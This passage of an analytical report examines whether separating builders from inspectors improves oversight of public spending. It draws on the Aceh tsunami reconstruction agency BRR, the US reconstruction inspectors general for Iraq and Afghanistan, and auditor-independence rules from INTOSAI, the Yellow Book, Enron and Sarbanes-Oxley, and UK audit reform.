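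Prosecutors questioned two senior BRR officials but did not publish the results. Gerak complained that they had investigated only a few of the suspected cases, among them a teacher-training programme and a dam. BRR did not hide every failure. It had reported the three runaway companies to the police, though in that case it could present itself as the victim. Gerak asked why BRR's officials had paid the companies without checking them first.

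Rp 100 billion is less than 0.5% of the Rp 21 trillion that the government had promised for Aceh, but Gerak presented it as a minimum. It covers only what a small group and a few audits had found, and nobody had a reliable estimate of the total.

### Who built the better houses

The best evidence on the quality of BRR's work comes from interviews with the people living in the houses. Henderson, Lee and local survey teams visited fishing villages in 2005, 2007 and 2009, eventually covering 199 along the coast, where the tsunami had destroyed almost everything. They interviewed village heads, local heads of the fishermen's association and several hundred fishing families in 90 of the villages. The refereed version of their work, *Organization of disaster aid delivery* (Henderson and Lee 2015), compares four types of implementer, the organisation that hires and supervises the builders.

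The first type, the donor-implementer, was an organisation such as the British Red Cross that raised money and ran its own projects. The second was an international implementer working for another donor; the largest was Habitat for Humanity. The third was a domestic implementer, often a short-lived local charity, also working for someone else. The fourth was BRR. Henderson and Lee used BRR's RAN database to work out which organisation was which, so outsiders did get some use from BRR's records. For quality, they used two measures of their own. Village heads rated each project from 1 (most houses badly built) to 3 (all well built), and fishermen said whether their own house had a leaky roof, cracked walls, a poor foundation or faulty plumbing.

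| Implementer | Houses in the survey villages | Projects | Village heads' average rating (1 to 3) | Average faults per house (0 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor-implementers | 18,009 | 115 | 2.76 | 0.78 |
| International implementers | 4,517 | 61 | 2.64 | 1.15 |
| Domestic implementers | 10,772 | 96 | 2.43 | 1.14 |
| BRR | 7,541 | 117 | 2.29 | 1.28 |

BRR came last on both measures, but these simple averages do not differ significantly. Henderson and Lee therefore ran regressions that allowed for each village's size, survival rate, destruction and distance from the capital, among other things. Donor-implementers scored 0.44 points higher than BRR when each was the main builder in a village, and international implementers scored about a third of a point higher. Domestic implementers were statistically indistinguishable from BRR, so it is safer to say that BRR was in the bottom group than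 that it was the worst.

The fishermen's answers showed the same pattern. Among 371 families whose account of who built their house matched the village head's, donor-implementers' houses had significantly fewer faults than BRR's. Henderson and Lee put the reduction at about 60%, though the usual conversion of their coefficient gives closer to 45%. International implementers also seemed to do better, but the sample had only 29 of their houses and the difference was not significant.

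Henderson and Lee argue that villages were matched with organisations almost at random, so the better organisations did not simply choose the easier villages. Thirty years of insurgency had kept foreign charities out of Aceh, so the organisations and the village heads knew nothing about each other. Maps were badly wrong. Organisations turned up with local guides and offered to "adopt" a village, which usually accepted the first offer. In one case a young lecturer happened to meet French officials through work, and they adopted the lecturer's village. BRR did not start operating effectively until more than six months after the tsunami, and Henderson and Lee write that it had little effective oversight of who went where. BRR's weakness as a coordinator therefore helps make their comparison credible.

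Village characteristics hardly predicted which type of organisation a village got. Of 48 estimated effects, one was significant at the 5% level, about what chance would produce. Villages that had savings clubs before the tsunami were more likely to get a donor-implementer, but the clubs did not predict better houses. BRR and domestic organisations did tend to avoid remote places. If building is harder in remote villages, this should have made BRR's results look better.

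A further test was less reassuring. It estimates how strong the unmeasured differences between villages would have to be, compared with the measured ones, to explain away a result. Researchers usually want a ratio above 1. For donor-implementers it was 0.55, so unmeasured differences about half as influential as the measured ones would be enough. Henderson and Lee note that the estimate is very imprecise and still think their result is probably valid. Their judgment seems reasonable given the chaos they describe, but it depends more on their fieldwork than on the statistics.

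None of this measures BRR's oversight. A cracked wall shows that a fault remained after whatever checks took place, but not whether an inspector missed it, reported it to a manager who did nothing, or agreed to keep quiet. BRR might have had honest inspectors and bad contractors.

The results also give only mixed support for separating implementation from oversight. The charities that did best both funded and implemented their projects, with no outside donor checking how they ran them. Domestic implementers had an outside donor and did no better than BRR. Henderson and Lee attribute this to contracts and reputation. Courts in Aceh were slow, so it was hard to force a builder to repair a wall. A donor that ran its own projects had one fewer contract to enforce. International implementers also had contracts to enforce, but they had a reputation to protect because they wanted work after the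 next disaster. BRR was due to close, so on this account it lacked that incentive.

The study did not measure reputation directly, and an agency's staff can have careers after it closes. One of BRR's deputies later became Indonesia's energy minister. Reputation did not always ensure good work by the charities either. Donor-implementers' advantage over BRR shrank as other organisations built more of the houses in the same village. They scored 0.60 higher than BRR when no other builder was present, but only about 0.21 higher when others had built 40% of the houses. Perhaps they took less care when a bad house was less obviously theirs.

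### BRR's defence

Several years after BRR closed, Kuntoro proudly told the Jakarta Post that the agency had met all its targets and built more homes, schools and health centres than initially requested. The scale of the rebuilding is hard to dispute, since aid delivered about 134,000 houses in four years, against 120,000 destroyed. BRR's retrospective, *10 Management Lessons for Host Governments Coordinating Post-disaster Reconstruction*, describes a US$6.7 billion effort involving some 900 organisations, and still calls BRR the coordinating agency.

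Donors also trusted the agency enough to keep paying. Promised disaster aid often fails to arrive, but by the end of 2007 donors, charities and the government had assigned 83% of their commitments to specific projects. Masyrafah and McKeon give part of the credit to Kuntoro's reputation and to BRR's continuous reporting. If they are right, BRR's reports helped to bring in the money, which also gave the agency a reason to favor good news.

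House counts make the programme look somewhat better than it was. By 2009, organisations had supplied 145% of the houses needed in the villages that Henderson and Lee surveyed, with need defined as surviving households minus surviving houses. Extended families split up to fill the extra houses.

Kuntoro also said that BRR took over the building because the houses built through local authorities in its first year were of low quality, with little supervision or accountability. On this account, BRR began with something like separate agencies for building and oversight, and gave that up because the builders were not good enough. This is a serious argument, since a local government that has just lost many of its staff may be unable to build well however closely it is inspected. But village heads generally gave an organisation's early and later houses the same rating. That finding covers all the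 implementers together, so it is only weak evidence against his account.

His main regret was the standard bidding procedure, which took 52 days. He wanted the authority to skip it, and thought auditors should not treat skipping it as an administrative error. BRR had some of this freedom early on, when a 2005 presidential regulation let it choose housing contractors directly until the middle of 2006. According to the KPK, the houses from this emergency period were widely criticized for an unaccountable process and disappointing results. BRR's own officials estimated that the transparency of ordinary state procurement cut contractors' bids by 20%.

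Kuntoro's complaint about the auditors themselves is harder to dismiss. He called auditing vital, because disasters attract thieves, but said the individual auditors kept changing and none had experience of post-disaster reconstruction. Auditors who know only the normal rules may well overlook a shallow foundation, though they can easily spot a missing tender. He also said the Finance Ministry and the Supreme Audit Agency had still not issued their audit result in the fifth year. BRR closed on 16 April 2009, after four years, leaving no managers to answer the auditors and no budget to repair houses.

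## Did reconstruction programmes with separate inspectors do better?

After a large disaster, every government must choose who will run the rebuilding, and BRR was one such choice. The *Disaster Recovery Framework Guide* (2020), which GFDRR, the World Bank's disaster recovery facility, wrote for governments making this choice, describes three arrangements. They differ in how much of the building and checking they assign to the same body.

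### Three ways to run a recovery

In the simplest arrangement, existing ministries rebuild their own sectors. The education ministry, for example, replaces the schools. This avoids the cost of a new body, but the ministries' staff may never have coordinated a recovery, and they still have their ordinary work to do.

A government can instead create a new agency, such as BRR, that "envisions, strategizes, plans, implements, and controls" the whole programme. GFDRR expects such an agency to have clear lines of responsibility and to handle complicated finances well, but warns that it is expensive to set up and that the ministries may resent it.

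The last arrangement is a coordinating unit inside an existing part of government. The unit gives guidance, keeps the programme on course and deals with donors, but it does not plan or build individual projects, so it has no projects of its own to defend. GFDRR reports that governments increasingly choose this model, and recommends it mainly because it is quick and gives everyone a single point of contact. Five years earlier, in its *Guide to Developing Disaster Recovery Frameworks* (2015), GFDRR accepted a lead agency having a critical role in carrying out the recovery plan and a central role in overseeing and evaluating it.

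GFDRR advises governments to put checks on the new agency's "potential unilateral actions". It proposes involving ministries, local governments, charities, residents and companies early and continuously, so that they set the programme's principles and building standards together. This would make it harder for an agency to lower its own standards, but it would not detect construction defects such as shallow foundations.

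For the later stages, GFDRR recommends outside financial audits, technical audits by engineers, and social audits, in which residents, charities and donors join the agency in judging what people received. It describes technical and social audits as relatively new. It also recommends that the main implementing agency conduct or guide the quarterly monitoring of results. GFDRR acknowledges that governments tend to run monitoring and evaluation systems for disaster recovery poorly or not at all, so misuse of funds may go unnoticed.

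### Pakistan and Haiti

After the 2005 earthquake, Pakistan created the Earthquake Reconstruction and Rehabilitation Authority (ERRA), a temporary central body under the Prime Minister's Secretariat. Carter (2015), in a research summary for the UK's aid department titled *Lessons learned for national state entities for recovery and reconstruction*, cites ERRA for setting up several tiers of offices to coordinate and carry out the work. Carter also reports GFDRR's view that rebuilding through local tiers is faster and fits local needs better, and mentions Pakistan's schools and health services as successful examples of rebuilding with future disasters in mind.

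These are achievements in delivery, and they don't show how honestly ERRA reported its failures. Adding tiers inside an agency does little to separate its functions.

Haiti used a model closer to the coordinating unit. After the January 2010 earthquake, the Interim Haiti Recovery Commission brought the government and its donors together for 18 months, under Prime Minister Jean-Max Bellerive and former US president Bill Clinton, then a UN envoy. Its job was to coordinate donors, plan the recovery, raise money, and monitor and evaluate results. It was not meant to fund or run projects, so on paper it avoided BRR's conflict of interest.

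The commission had few other strengths. Carter's summary of the evaluations describes long delays in setting it up, and key staff with too little experience and authority. Board members did not supervise its performance closely and could not hold it to its work plans. Because donors shared control of it, the Haitian government never regarded it as a Haitian institution, and may have undermined it from the start. Many meetings were held in English, in places where most Haitians could not easily get through security.

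The commission also had very little to monitor progress against. Government bodies and international organisations each produced their own recovery plans, which tended to lack budgets and timelines, and GFDRR notes that Haiti had no schedule of recovery activities within or across sectors. Without a due date for a school, an inspector cannot report that it is late. When the commission's mandate ran out, no permanent recovery agency replaced it as planned, and ordinary government bodies took over its work.

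BRR, by contrast, had the rank of a ministry and the backing of the President and parliament, and Carter treats these as reasons why ministries and large donors took it seriously. Aceh and Haiti differed in many other ways, so the comparison cannot show that BRR's model was better, but it does show that keeping a monitor out of construction achieves little if the monitor has no authority over the builders.

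### Two inspectors with no projects of their own

The United States separated implementation from oversight much more fully in Iraq and Afghanistan. The Defense Department, the State Department and the aid agency USAID paid for the rebuilding and managed the contractors. Congress assigned oversight to two separate offices that ran no projects, the Special Inspector General for Iraq Reconstruction (SIGIR) and the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR).

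SIGAR's *Final Report* (2025) explains how the Afghan office worked. Congress created it in 2008, six years after the funding began, to audit and investigate all US government spending on Afghan reconstruction. It had the legal powers of an ordinary inspector general but did not belong to any department. No agency head could cancel its audits or investigations, and it could publish without a department's approval. Every quarter it reported to Congress on the whole reconstruction effort, including any earlier recommendations that departments had not acted on.

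Its reach across departments mattered because many projects were joint. Four departments and agencies helped build Afghanistan's courts, for example, so an inspector inside one of them could have examined only part of the work.

SIGAR's weak point was access. Its staff needed US military escorts to visit dangerous places, so they relied for protection on the Defense Department, which spent most of the money. From 2013, worsening security restricted their travel. The pandemic ended trips within Afghanistan in March 2020, and all the staff left when the Afghan government fell in August 2021. SIGAR also complained of poor cooperation, missing records and constant turnover, with Defense officials leaving every six to nine months.

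The table sets SIGAR's totals beside those of the Iraq office, as the watchdog group POGO summarised them.

| | Iraq (SIGIR) | Afghanistan (SIGAR) |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction money | $53 billion spent by early 2013 | $148.2 billion appropriated by mid-2025 |
| Waste, fraud and abuse identified | At least $8 billion | $26.0 to $29.2 billion |
| As a share of the money | At least 15% | 18% to 20% |
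| Recommendations | 487 | Nearly 1,500 |
| Criminal convictions | 90 | 171 |
| Contractors suspended | 106 | 141 |
| Contractors debarred | 139 | 582 |

Little of the Afghan total was theft. SIGAR classed about $594 million as fraud and $1.3 billion as abuse, together roughly 6% of the total. Most of the rest came from programmes that it judged to have failed. The largest item is the $7.3 billion that the United States spent fighting the drug trade in Afghanistan, which was still producing more than 90% of the world's opium in 2018. Another $4.7 billion went on projects to stabilise districts after troops had driven insurgents out. A further $486 million bought 20 transport aircraft that barely flew, and the government sold 16 of them as scrap for $32,000.

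Counting the full cost of a failed programme as waste is defensible, but it also produces the largest figure. Congress pays an inspector to find waste, so an inspector may lean towards finding more of it, just as a builder leans towards finding less. One of SIGAR's last exercises suggests that this bias was not very strong. In late 2024, three years after the Taliban took over, it inspected 90 roads, hospitals, power lines and other civilian projects that had cost at least $1.4 billion, and reported that 78 were working and in use as intended.

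### Did anyone act on the findings?

In July 2011 the State Department told SIGIR that it had acted on most of 45 open recommendations about Iraq and had closed 38. SIGIR agreed to close only 13, and found that the department had implemented four of those. It closed another five because the department said it would not carry them out. Missing paperwork may explain part of the gap, since SIGIR was also asking the department for more documents. Even so, this is an unusually direct comparison of an agency's account of its own corrections with an outsider's, and the two differ widely.

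The military's better record in Iraq partly reflects recommendations that became obsolete. SIGIR closed 24 of 26 open recommendations to the Defense Department's agencies that year. Of the 15 addressed to the main US command in Iraq, it closed eight because the command had implemented them and seven because events had made them obsolete. An agency can therefore have recommendations closed without implementing them, if it waits until they no longer apply.

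The Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR) counted 73% of its recommendations as implemented by September 2025. USAID had implemented 86% of those addressed to it, the State Department 74% and the Defense Department 59%. SIGAR found in a 2020 review that 80% of the Defense Department's open recommendations were more than a year old, although federal rules call for action within 12 months. The department had named a senior official to follow up its own inspector general's audits, but not SIGAR's.

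Defense's record seems to have worsened over time. By SIGAR's count, the department had implemented 161 of the 209 recommendations it received up to June 2014, or 77%. The final tally was 321 of 543. If SIGAR counted the same way both times, Defense implemented 160 of the 334 recommendations that came later, or about 48%. Some of these probably became pointless when the Afghan army ceased to exist. The department's explanation, which Stars and Stripes reported in 2020, was that it sometimes disagreed with SIGAR's solutions, and sometimes acted but never heard whether SIGAR thought that was enough.

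SIGAR decided for itself when a recommendation counted as implemented, so these percentages are a kind of self-review. Inside Government Contracts (2015), a legal blog, complained that SIGAR's early count did not define "implemented" and gave few details on whether the changes had worked. SIGAR's final report explains the procedure more clearly. A department had to supply documents showing what it had done, and if two years passed without a resolution, SIGAR gave it 90 days' warning and then closed the recommendation as unimplemented. This makes the count harder to inflate, but it still measures whether a department changed something, which is easier to establish than whether the change saved money.

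### Recording waste and preventing it

Critics can fairly question what 17 years of SIGAR's oversight achieved for the United States, and the Afghan payroll is their clearest evidence. In April 2011 SIGAR reported that the Afghan interior ministry's unreliable personnel records put American money for salaries at risk. In January 2015 it reported that the United States was paying "ghost" policemen, and in April that it was paying ghost soldiers. In July 2022 it reported that the Defense Department had spent $64 million on a new payroll system that did not work as intended, and had made at least $232 million in improper payments. Across the four reports, it estimated that the department had overpaid by more than $500 million out of about $3 billion, and said that the department had continued to disregard SIGAR's recommendations.

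SIGAR did prevent some waste. In 2013 it reported that the Defense Department was planning more permanent buildings than Afghan forces needed. The department then dropped some of them, saving an estimated $600 million. In 2014 SIGAR questioned a plan to buy two more cargo planes for the Afghan air force, which was underusing the two it had. The department bought only one, saving $40 million.

Both of these reports arrived before the department had spent the money. SIGAR's report on a $36 million command centre in Helmand province came too late for that. The American general in charge there had asked the department not to build it, because existing facilities were good enough. A more senior general refused, saying it would not be prudent to cancel a project that Congress had already funded. The building was nearly complete by April 2013, and SIGAR's report came out in May 2015. The general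 in Helmand had correctly objected in time to stop the project, while SIGAR could only tell Congress afterwards that he had been overruled.

SIGAR estimates that it saved about $4.6 billion, though some of those savings are only potential. That is about 18 cents for every dollar of waste it estimates it identified.

When SIGAR released its final report, its acting head, Gene Aloise, told reporters that many people had known the war was not working. Aloise said SIGAR's quarterly reports had shown, for instance, that more and more districts were falling to the Taliban, and that "you could predict the future" from them (Defense One, 2025). On this view, the fault lay with the people who read the reports rather than with the inspector.

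That is a good defence of SIGAR's honesty, but it also supports much of the critics' case. SIGAR could investigate, recommend and publish, and its work could lead to prosecutions, but the departments decided whether to change a programme and Congress decided whether to keep funding it. If the warnings were as plain as Aloise suggests, an independent inspector with direct access to the legislature was not enough to stop a programme that both Congress and the executive branch wanted to continue.

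Auditing also could not have prevented much of the waste. Several former senior officials told SIGAR that success may never have been possible under any strategy, and SIGAR warned against hoping that better technique can make up for a flawed premise. John Sopko, who ran the office from 2012 to 2025, thought the final report should have focused more on the big issues and less on listing every audit, according to Straight Arrow News' *US spent $145 billion rebuilding Afghanistan. Nearly $30 billion was wasted*. An office that examines individual contracts can easily miss whether the whole effort makes sense, although SIGAR did publish 16 broader reports on the lessons of the reconstruction.

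We don't know how much worse reconstruction would have gone without SIGAR, because there is no similar war in which the United States had no inspector. SIGAR's effect on public knowledge is easier to judge. It found that the departments rarely did enough monitoring and evaluation to understand what their programmes achieved, and often treated the amount spent as the measure of success. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this drift towards work that is easy to measure. Without SIGAR, Congress and the public would have had to rely much more on those same departments for information about the rebuilding.

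In Iraq and Afghanistan, programmes with separate inspectors probably did not waste much less, but outsiders learned much more about how the programmes were doing.

### How secure is an inspector?

The special inspectors were unusual because they worked outside every department. Most American inspectors general work inside one, under the Inspector General Act, which Congress passed in 1978 in response to Watergate. The President can dismiss them. After President Trump removed two in 2020, citing a loss of confidence, Congress tightened the law (The Washington Times, 2025). Since 2022 the President has had to give Congress 30 days' notice of a dismissal and a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons" (quoted in Law & Crime).

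On 24 January 2025, four days into his second term, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's record of *Storch v. Hegseth*, each received a two-sentence email that cited "changing priorities", and their departments then cut off their access to buildings, devices and networks. Congress had received no notice. In February the White House also dismissed USAID's inspector general, a day after his office warned that the dismantling of USAID had left it unable to track $8.2 billion in unspent humanitarian aid (Knickmeyer 2025, *White House fires USAID inspector general a day after his office warns*). The timing does not prove that the warning caused the dismissal, but other inspectors almost certainly noticed it.

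Eight of the January group sued. At a hearing in March, the government's lawyer did not dispute that the President had failed to give the notice described in the law, but argued that the notice was not a requirement, according to ABC News' *Trump probably 'violated the law' when he fired independent watchdogs, judge says*. In September Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the President had broken the law, and called this "obvious". But she refused to reinstate the inspectors, because the President could then have sent Congress the notice and dismissed them again 30 days later, according to CBS News' *Judge won't reinstate 8 government watchdogs fired by Trump*. By the time of the ruling, he had nominated replacements at five of the eight agencies, and the Senate had confirmed one.

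The ruling shows how little the 2022 rule protects an inspector. The rule gives Congress a month to object, but it does not let an inspector stay if the President is determined to remove them. When the President ignored the rule, the judge left open only an ordinary legal remedy, such as back pay.

Reyes put the rest of the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, about a dismissed member of the Federal Trade Commission. On 29 June 2026 the Court held that the President may dismiss the heads of independent agencies without cause (Newhouse, 2026, *President can fire independent agency heads without cause, Supreme Court rules*). The inspectors' case is somewhat different, because their law never required the President to have good cause, only to give notice and reasons. But the ruling makes it harder for them to argue that Congress may still demand even that much.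 In July Reyes told both sides to prepare for motions that could decide the case without a trial.

Congress itself ended SIGAR, setting a closing date of 31 January 2026 in the defence act for fiscal year 2025. The office spent its last year writing the final audit that its founding law required. The closure was probably not retaliation, since most of the spending had stopped when the Afghan government fell. A temporary inspector is a sensible design for a temporary programme, and it avoids creating an office that has to keep finding waste to justify its existence. But once the office closes, it can't follow up on its unfinished work. SIGAR still had five open recommendations in September 2025, and it passed them to the inspectors general of the departments concerned.

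## How do auditors avoid auditing their own decisions?

SIGAR could recommend that the Defense Department cancel a building but had no power to cancel it. Its inspectors therefore had no decision of their own to defend when they later visited the site. Some national auditors have much more say over what governments spend, and governments often want their auditors' advice, so the profession has had to work out how far auditors can go before they are auditing their own decisions.

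### Checking before and after the money is spent

The world's national auditors belong to the International Organisation of Supreme Audit Institutions (INTOSAI), which adopted its founding principles in Peru in 1977. The current edition, *The Lima Declaration* (2019), distinguishes internal auditors, who belong to a ministry and answer to its head, from external auditors, who do neither. Under the declaration, internal auditors should be as independent as a country's constitution allows. The supreme audit institution checks whether they do their job well, and if they do, the two can divide the work.

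The Lima Declaration also distinguishes checking before money is spent (pre-audit) from checking afterwards (post-audit). Suppose the housing agency cannot pay a builder until a state auditor signs the invoice. An auditor who learns that a trench is too shallow can refuse to sign, and the money stays in the treasury. The declaration accepts that pre-audit can prevent damage, but objects that it creates too much work and risks "blurring responsibilities".

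In the housing case, the auditor might approve payment for all 8,000 houses before anyone discovers the 600 bad foundations. The agency's head can then answer any criticism by saying that the auditor approved the payments. By approving them, the auditor has become one of the managers, and must explain 600 of their own signatures when examining the agency's accounts at the end of the year.

INTOSAI requires every supreme audit institution to carry out post-audits and leaves pre-audit to each country's law. Portugal's national audit court, for example, has to approve many large public contracts before they can take financial effect. One defence of such systems is that the auditor checks only whether the law allows the payment, not whether the project is worth building. This leaves the auditor with less to defend later, but it also prevents less damage, because a builder's invoice can be lawful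 even when the foundations are too shallow.

Under the declaration, a government remains fully responsible for what it does and cannot excuse itself by citing audit findings, unless they were legally binding judgments. This rule settles who is legally responsible, but it doesn't make auditors less reluctant to reopen payments they approved.

Advice causes a similar problem. Under the Lima rules, auditors may give expert opinions to parliament and the administration, including comments on draft laws. Officials alone decide whether to follow the advice, and it must not anticipate what a later audit will find. However, the same part of the declaration says governments should adopt accounting rules only after the supreme audit institution has agreed to them. An auditor who had agreed that a house counts as complete once it has a roof would find it awkward to challenge the agency's count of completed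 houses. INTOSAI seems to have accepted this risk to get sensible accounts.

### The eight principles

In 2007 INTOSAI's members met in Mexico and turned the Lima rules into eight principles, which INTOSAI's *Lima Declaration, Mexico Declaration* prints together with the older text. A supreme audit institution needs:

1. a law that spells out its independence, and that the country actually applies;
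2. a head with secure tenure and legal immunity for official acts;
3. a broad mandate and full discretion in carrying it out;
4. unrestricted access to information;
5. the right and the duty to report;
6. freedom to decide what its reports contain, when they appear and how to publish them;
7. a working system for following up its recommendations;
8. control over its own money and staff.

Most of these protect the auditor from the government. The third also guards against the auditor's own conflicts of interest. Under it, a supreme audit institution should not be involved, or appear to be involved, in managing the organisations it audits, and its staff should not grow too close to the people they audit.

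Under the same principle, auditors examine how a government carries out its policies but do not judge the policies themselves, unless the law requires it. This keeps them out of party politics, and it also makes it harder for them to report that a whole programme is based on a mistake.

The Mexico Declaration came with detailed provisions on how to apply each principle, and INTOSAI conceded at the time that no supreme audit institution met all of them.

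### The American procedure

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) publishes *Government Auditing Standards*, known as the Yellow Book. Inspectors general follow it, and so do the auditors of many states, cities and charities that spend federal money. It gives auditors a procedure for deciding whether they are still independent, whereas INTOSAI's declarations mostly state what independence requires. The procedure starts from seven threats to independence, which the table applies to the housing agency.

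| Threat | How it could arise at the housing agency |
|---|---|
| Self-interest | The auditor owns shares in one of the builders |
| Self-review | The auditor designed the database that counts finished houses |
| Bias | The auditor campaigned against the rebuilding programme |
| Familiarity | The auditor's sister runs the agency's finance office |
| Undue influence | The minister threatens to replace the auditor over a draft report |
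| Management participation | The auditor sits on the committee that chooses builders |
| Structural | The audit office is a branch of the agency it audits |

An auditor looks for these threats before and during the work and judges how serious they are, both individually and together. If a threat is significant, the auditor must apply safeguards that remove it or reduce it to an acceptable level. The level is acceptable if a reasonable and informed outsider would still trust the auditor's judgment. If no safeguard is good enough, the auditor's independence is impaired and the auditor should not do the audit.

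Separate rules cover non-audit services, meaning any other work an auditor does for the same client. Some of these services are always incompatible with auditing the client. An auditor may not approve the client's transactions, take custody of its assets, direct its staff, decide which recommendations it will adopt, or design a computer system that matters to the subject of the audit. An auditor also may not run the continuous checks that form part of the client's own controls. Signing the builders' invoices as a condition of payment would probably break these rules.

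Auditors may provide other services only if the client appoints a manager with enough skill, knowledge or experience to oversee the work and accepts responsibility for the results. The auditor must record this in writing. Common safeguards include keeping the people who did the extra work off the audit team, having another auditor review the result, and hiring a second firm to redo part of the audit.

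Many small towns have no accountant who can turn their ledgers into financial statements, so they ask the auditor to do it, and the auditor then gives an opinion on statements that the auditor prepared. The Yellow Book treats this as a significant threat to the auditor's independence but allows it with documented safeguards. The town's manager must understand the work well enough to oversee it but does not have to be able to do it. A town that cannot prepare its own statements may not have anyone who can spot a mistake in them, but a ban would leave some towns without statements.

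A harder problem is that auditors assess the threats to their own independence, and could lose a fee or a working relationship if they find too many. To address this, the Yellow Book requires outside auditors to review every audit organisation's work at least every three years. GAO follows this rule too, and has invited teams from other countries' supreme audit institutions to review it, which seems wise because GAO also writes the standards.

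A law may require a government audit office to provide a service that impairs its independence. The office must then disclose this, and it may not claim full compliance with the standards in any audit that the impairment affects.

### An auditor with the power to cut

The US Congress once gave its own auditor an executive job. The Balanced Budget and Emergency Deficit Control Act of 1985, better known as Gramm-Rudman-Hollings, set a limit on the federal deficit that would fall to zero in 1991. If the projected deficit exceeded the limit by too much, automatic cuts would follow. The President's and Congress's budget offices each had to estimate the deficit and calculate the cuts, programme by programme. The Comptroller General, who heads GAO, reviewed their figures and reported the final cuts to the President, who had to order exactly those cuts.

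Mike Synar, a congressman who had voted against the Act, sued, and in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) the Supreme Court struck the arrangement down by seven votes to two. The President appoints the Comptroller General for a single 15-year term from names that congressional leaders suggest, but Congress can remove the Comptroller General for stated reasons such as neglect of duty. Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for five justices, reasoned that this removal power gave Congress control over the official. He concluded that the Comptroller General would be doing executive work by interpreting the law and deciding what cuts it required, and that Congress may not control the execution of the laws it passes.

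Two more justices agreed with the result for a different reason. Justice John Paul Stevens thought the Comptroller General was an agent of Congress because of the office's many duties to Congress, regardless of the removal rule. He reasoned that Congress can make policy that binds the whole nation, as the cuts would, only by passing a law, so it could not have one of its agents make that policy instead.

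Justice Byron White, dissenting, thought the majority had greatly exaggerated the importance of Congress's power to remove the Comptroller General. Congress had never used that power, and doing so would require specific grounds and a resolution that the President could veto. White had a point in practice, since the Comptroller General may have been one of the most secure officials in Washington.

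The ruling concerned the separation of powers, and the Court did not consider whether GAO would be auditing its own work. It would have been, because the Act required the President's order to follow the Comptroller General's figures and then required the Comptroller General to report on whether the order had complied with the law. In 1987 Congress gave the President's budget office the decision on cuts and left the compliance report with GAO.

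The case is useful beyond American law because the link to Congress that makes GAO a good auditor of the executive also disqualified it from doing the executive's job. GAO can criticise the departments freely because it answers to Congress and they cannot dismiss its head.

### Enron and the firm that advised it

Private auditors face the same temptation, with more money at stake. Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron. In 2000, Enron paid it about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Andersen had also run Enron's internal audit for some years in the 1990s.

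Enron kept debts and losses out of its accounts by moving them to partnerships, some of which its finance chief managed. Andersen advised on how to structure and account for some of these deals, and then audited the accounts that contained them. A committee of Enron's board, led by William Powers, investigated the collapse and found that Andersen had billed $5.7 million for advice on just two groups of partnerships, on top of its normal audit fee. In November 2001 Enron cut its reported profits for the previous four years by more than half a billion dollars. It filed for bankruptcy a few weeks later.

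Andersen had an internal safeguard, the Professional Standards Group, a unit of experts in Chicago who advised its audit teams on difficult questions. Carl Bass, a member of the group, objected to some of Enron's accounting. The Houston team did not always follow the group's advice, and in March 2001, after Enron complained, Andersen took Bass off Enron matters. The reviewers had the right expertise and had played no part in the original advice, but they depended on a firm that wanted to keep the client.

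Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 201 bars a firm that audits a listed company from selling it certain other services at the same time:

- bookkeeping;
- designing or installing financial information systems;
- valuations and fairness opinions;
- actuarial work;
- internal audit;
- management or human resources functions;
- broking, investment advice and investment banking;
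- legal services and expert services unrelated to the audit.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a regulator, can add to the list of non-audit work that auditors may not do for a company they audit. The company's audit committee, a group of its directors, must approve any other non-audit work in advance, including tax advice.

Section 201 would have stopped Andersen from running Enron's internal audit. It does less about the partnerships, because an auditor may still tell a client how the accounting rules would treat a planned deal, and this can be hard to distinguish from helping to design the deal.

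It is also unclear whether the banned services were the usual cause of bad audits. In 2004 the accounting researchers William Kinney, Zoe-Vonna Palmrose and Susan Scholz compared the fees of American companies that later had to correct their accounts with the fees of similar companies that did not. Companies that bought systems design or internal audit from their auditor were not significantly more likely to have made a correction. Those that bought tax services were less likely to have made one, perhaps because the auditor learned more about the business. Those that bought some other, unspecified services were more likely to have made one. These are correlations, and an auditor reluctant to challenge a client might also fail to demand a correction, so the results do not show that the banned services were harmless. But they fit the argument that an insider's knowledge is useful.

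The larger problem is that Enron chose and paid its auditor. Even if Andersen had sold Enron no advice, it would have had $25 million a year in audit fees at stake. Companies still pay their auditors, although Sarbanes-Oxley moved the choice of auditor from managers to the audit committee and required the partner in charge of each audit to be replaced after five years.

### Separating the audit business from the rest

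British regulators went further and tried to change how the firms themselves work. Carillion, a large construction and outsourcing company that KPMG had audited throughout its 19 years, collapsed in January 2018. In 2019 the Competition and Markets Authority recommended a law to separate audit from consulting within the biggest firms. No such law followed, so in July 2020 the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors, asked Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC to separate the two by June 2024.

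Each firm kept a single owner but had to run its audit practice as a separate business, with its own accounts and a board that included independent members. Audit partners were to spend most of their time on audit. Their shared profits should not persistently exceed what the audit practice earned, so that they would not depend on the consultants for their income.

Section 201 does not stop a firm from paying its audit partners out of consulting profits, even if the firm sells no advice to the company it audits. Partners paid this way have reason to keep potential consulting clients happy. The British approach addresses this pressure by separating audit from consulting within the firm, like the walled-off unit inside a ministry, but the same leadership remains in charge of both.

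Fully separating auditing from consulting might be cleaner, but auditors need specialists in tax, pensions and valuation, many of whom work on the consulting side. EY planned to split its audit and consulting businesses worldwide but abandoned the plan in April 2023, partly because its American partners disagreed over how many tax specialists the audit firm should keep.

The share of the large firms' audits that passed FRC inspection rose while they were carrying out the separation. But the firms were also facing large fines and spending more on audit quality, so it is hard to say how much the separation contributed.

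### England's Audit Commission and its successors

From 1983 the Audit Commission, a national public body, appointed each English council's auditor, so a council could not dismiss its auditor for an unwelcome report. The Commission also wrote the code that auditors had to follow, set their fees and monitored their work. Its own auditors carried out about 70% of the audits, and private firms did the rest.

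The Audit Commission wrote the audit rules, decided how much work its own staff would get and judged the quality of that work. Ministers announced its abolition in 2010. They objected to its cost and to its combined role as regulator, buyer and provider of audits. The Commission transferred its auditors to private firms in 2012 and closed in 2015.

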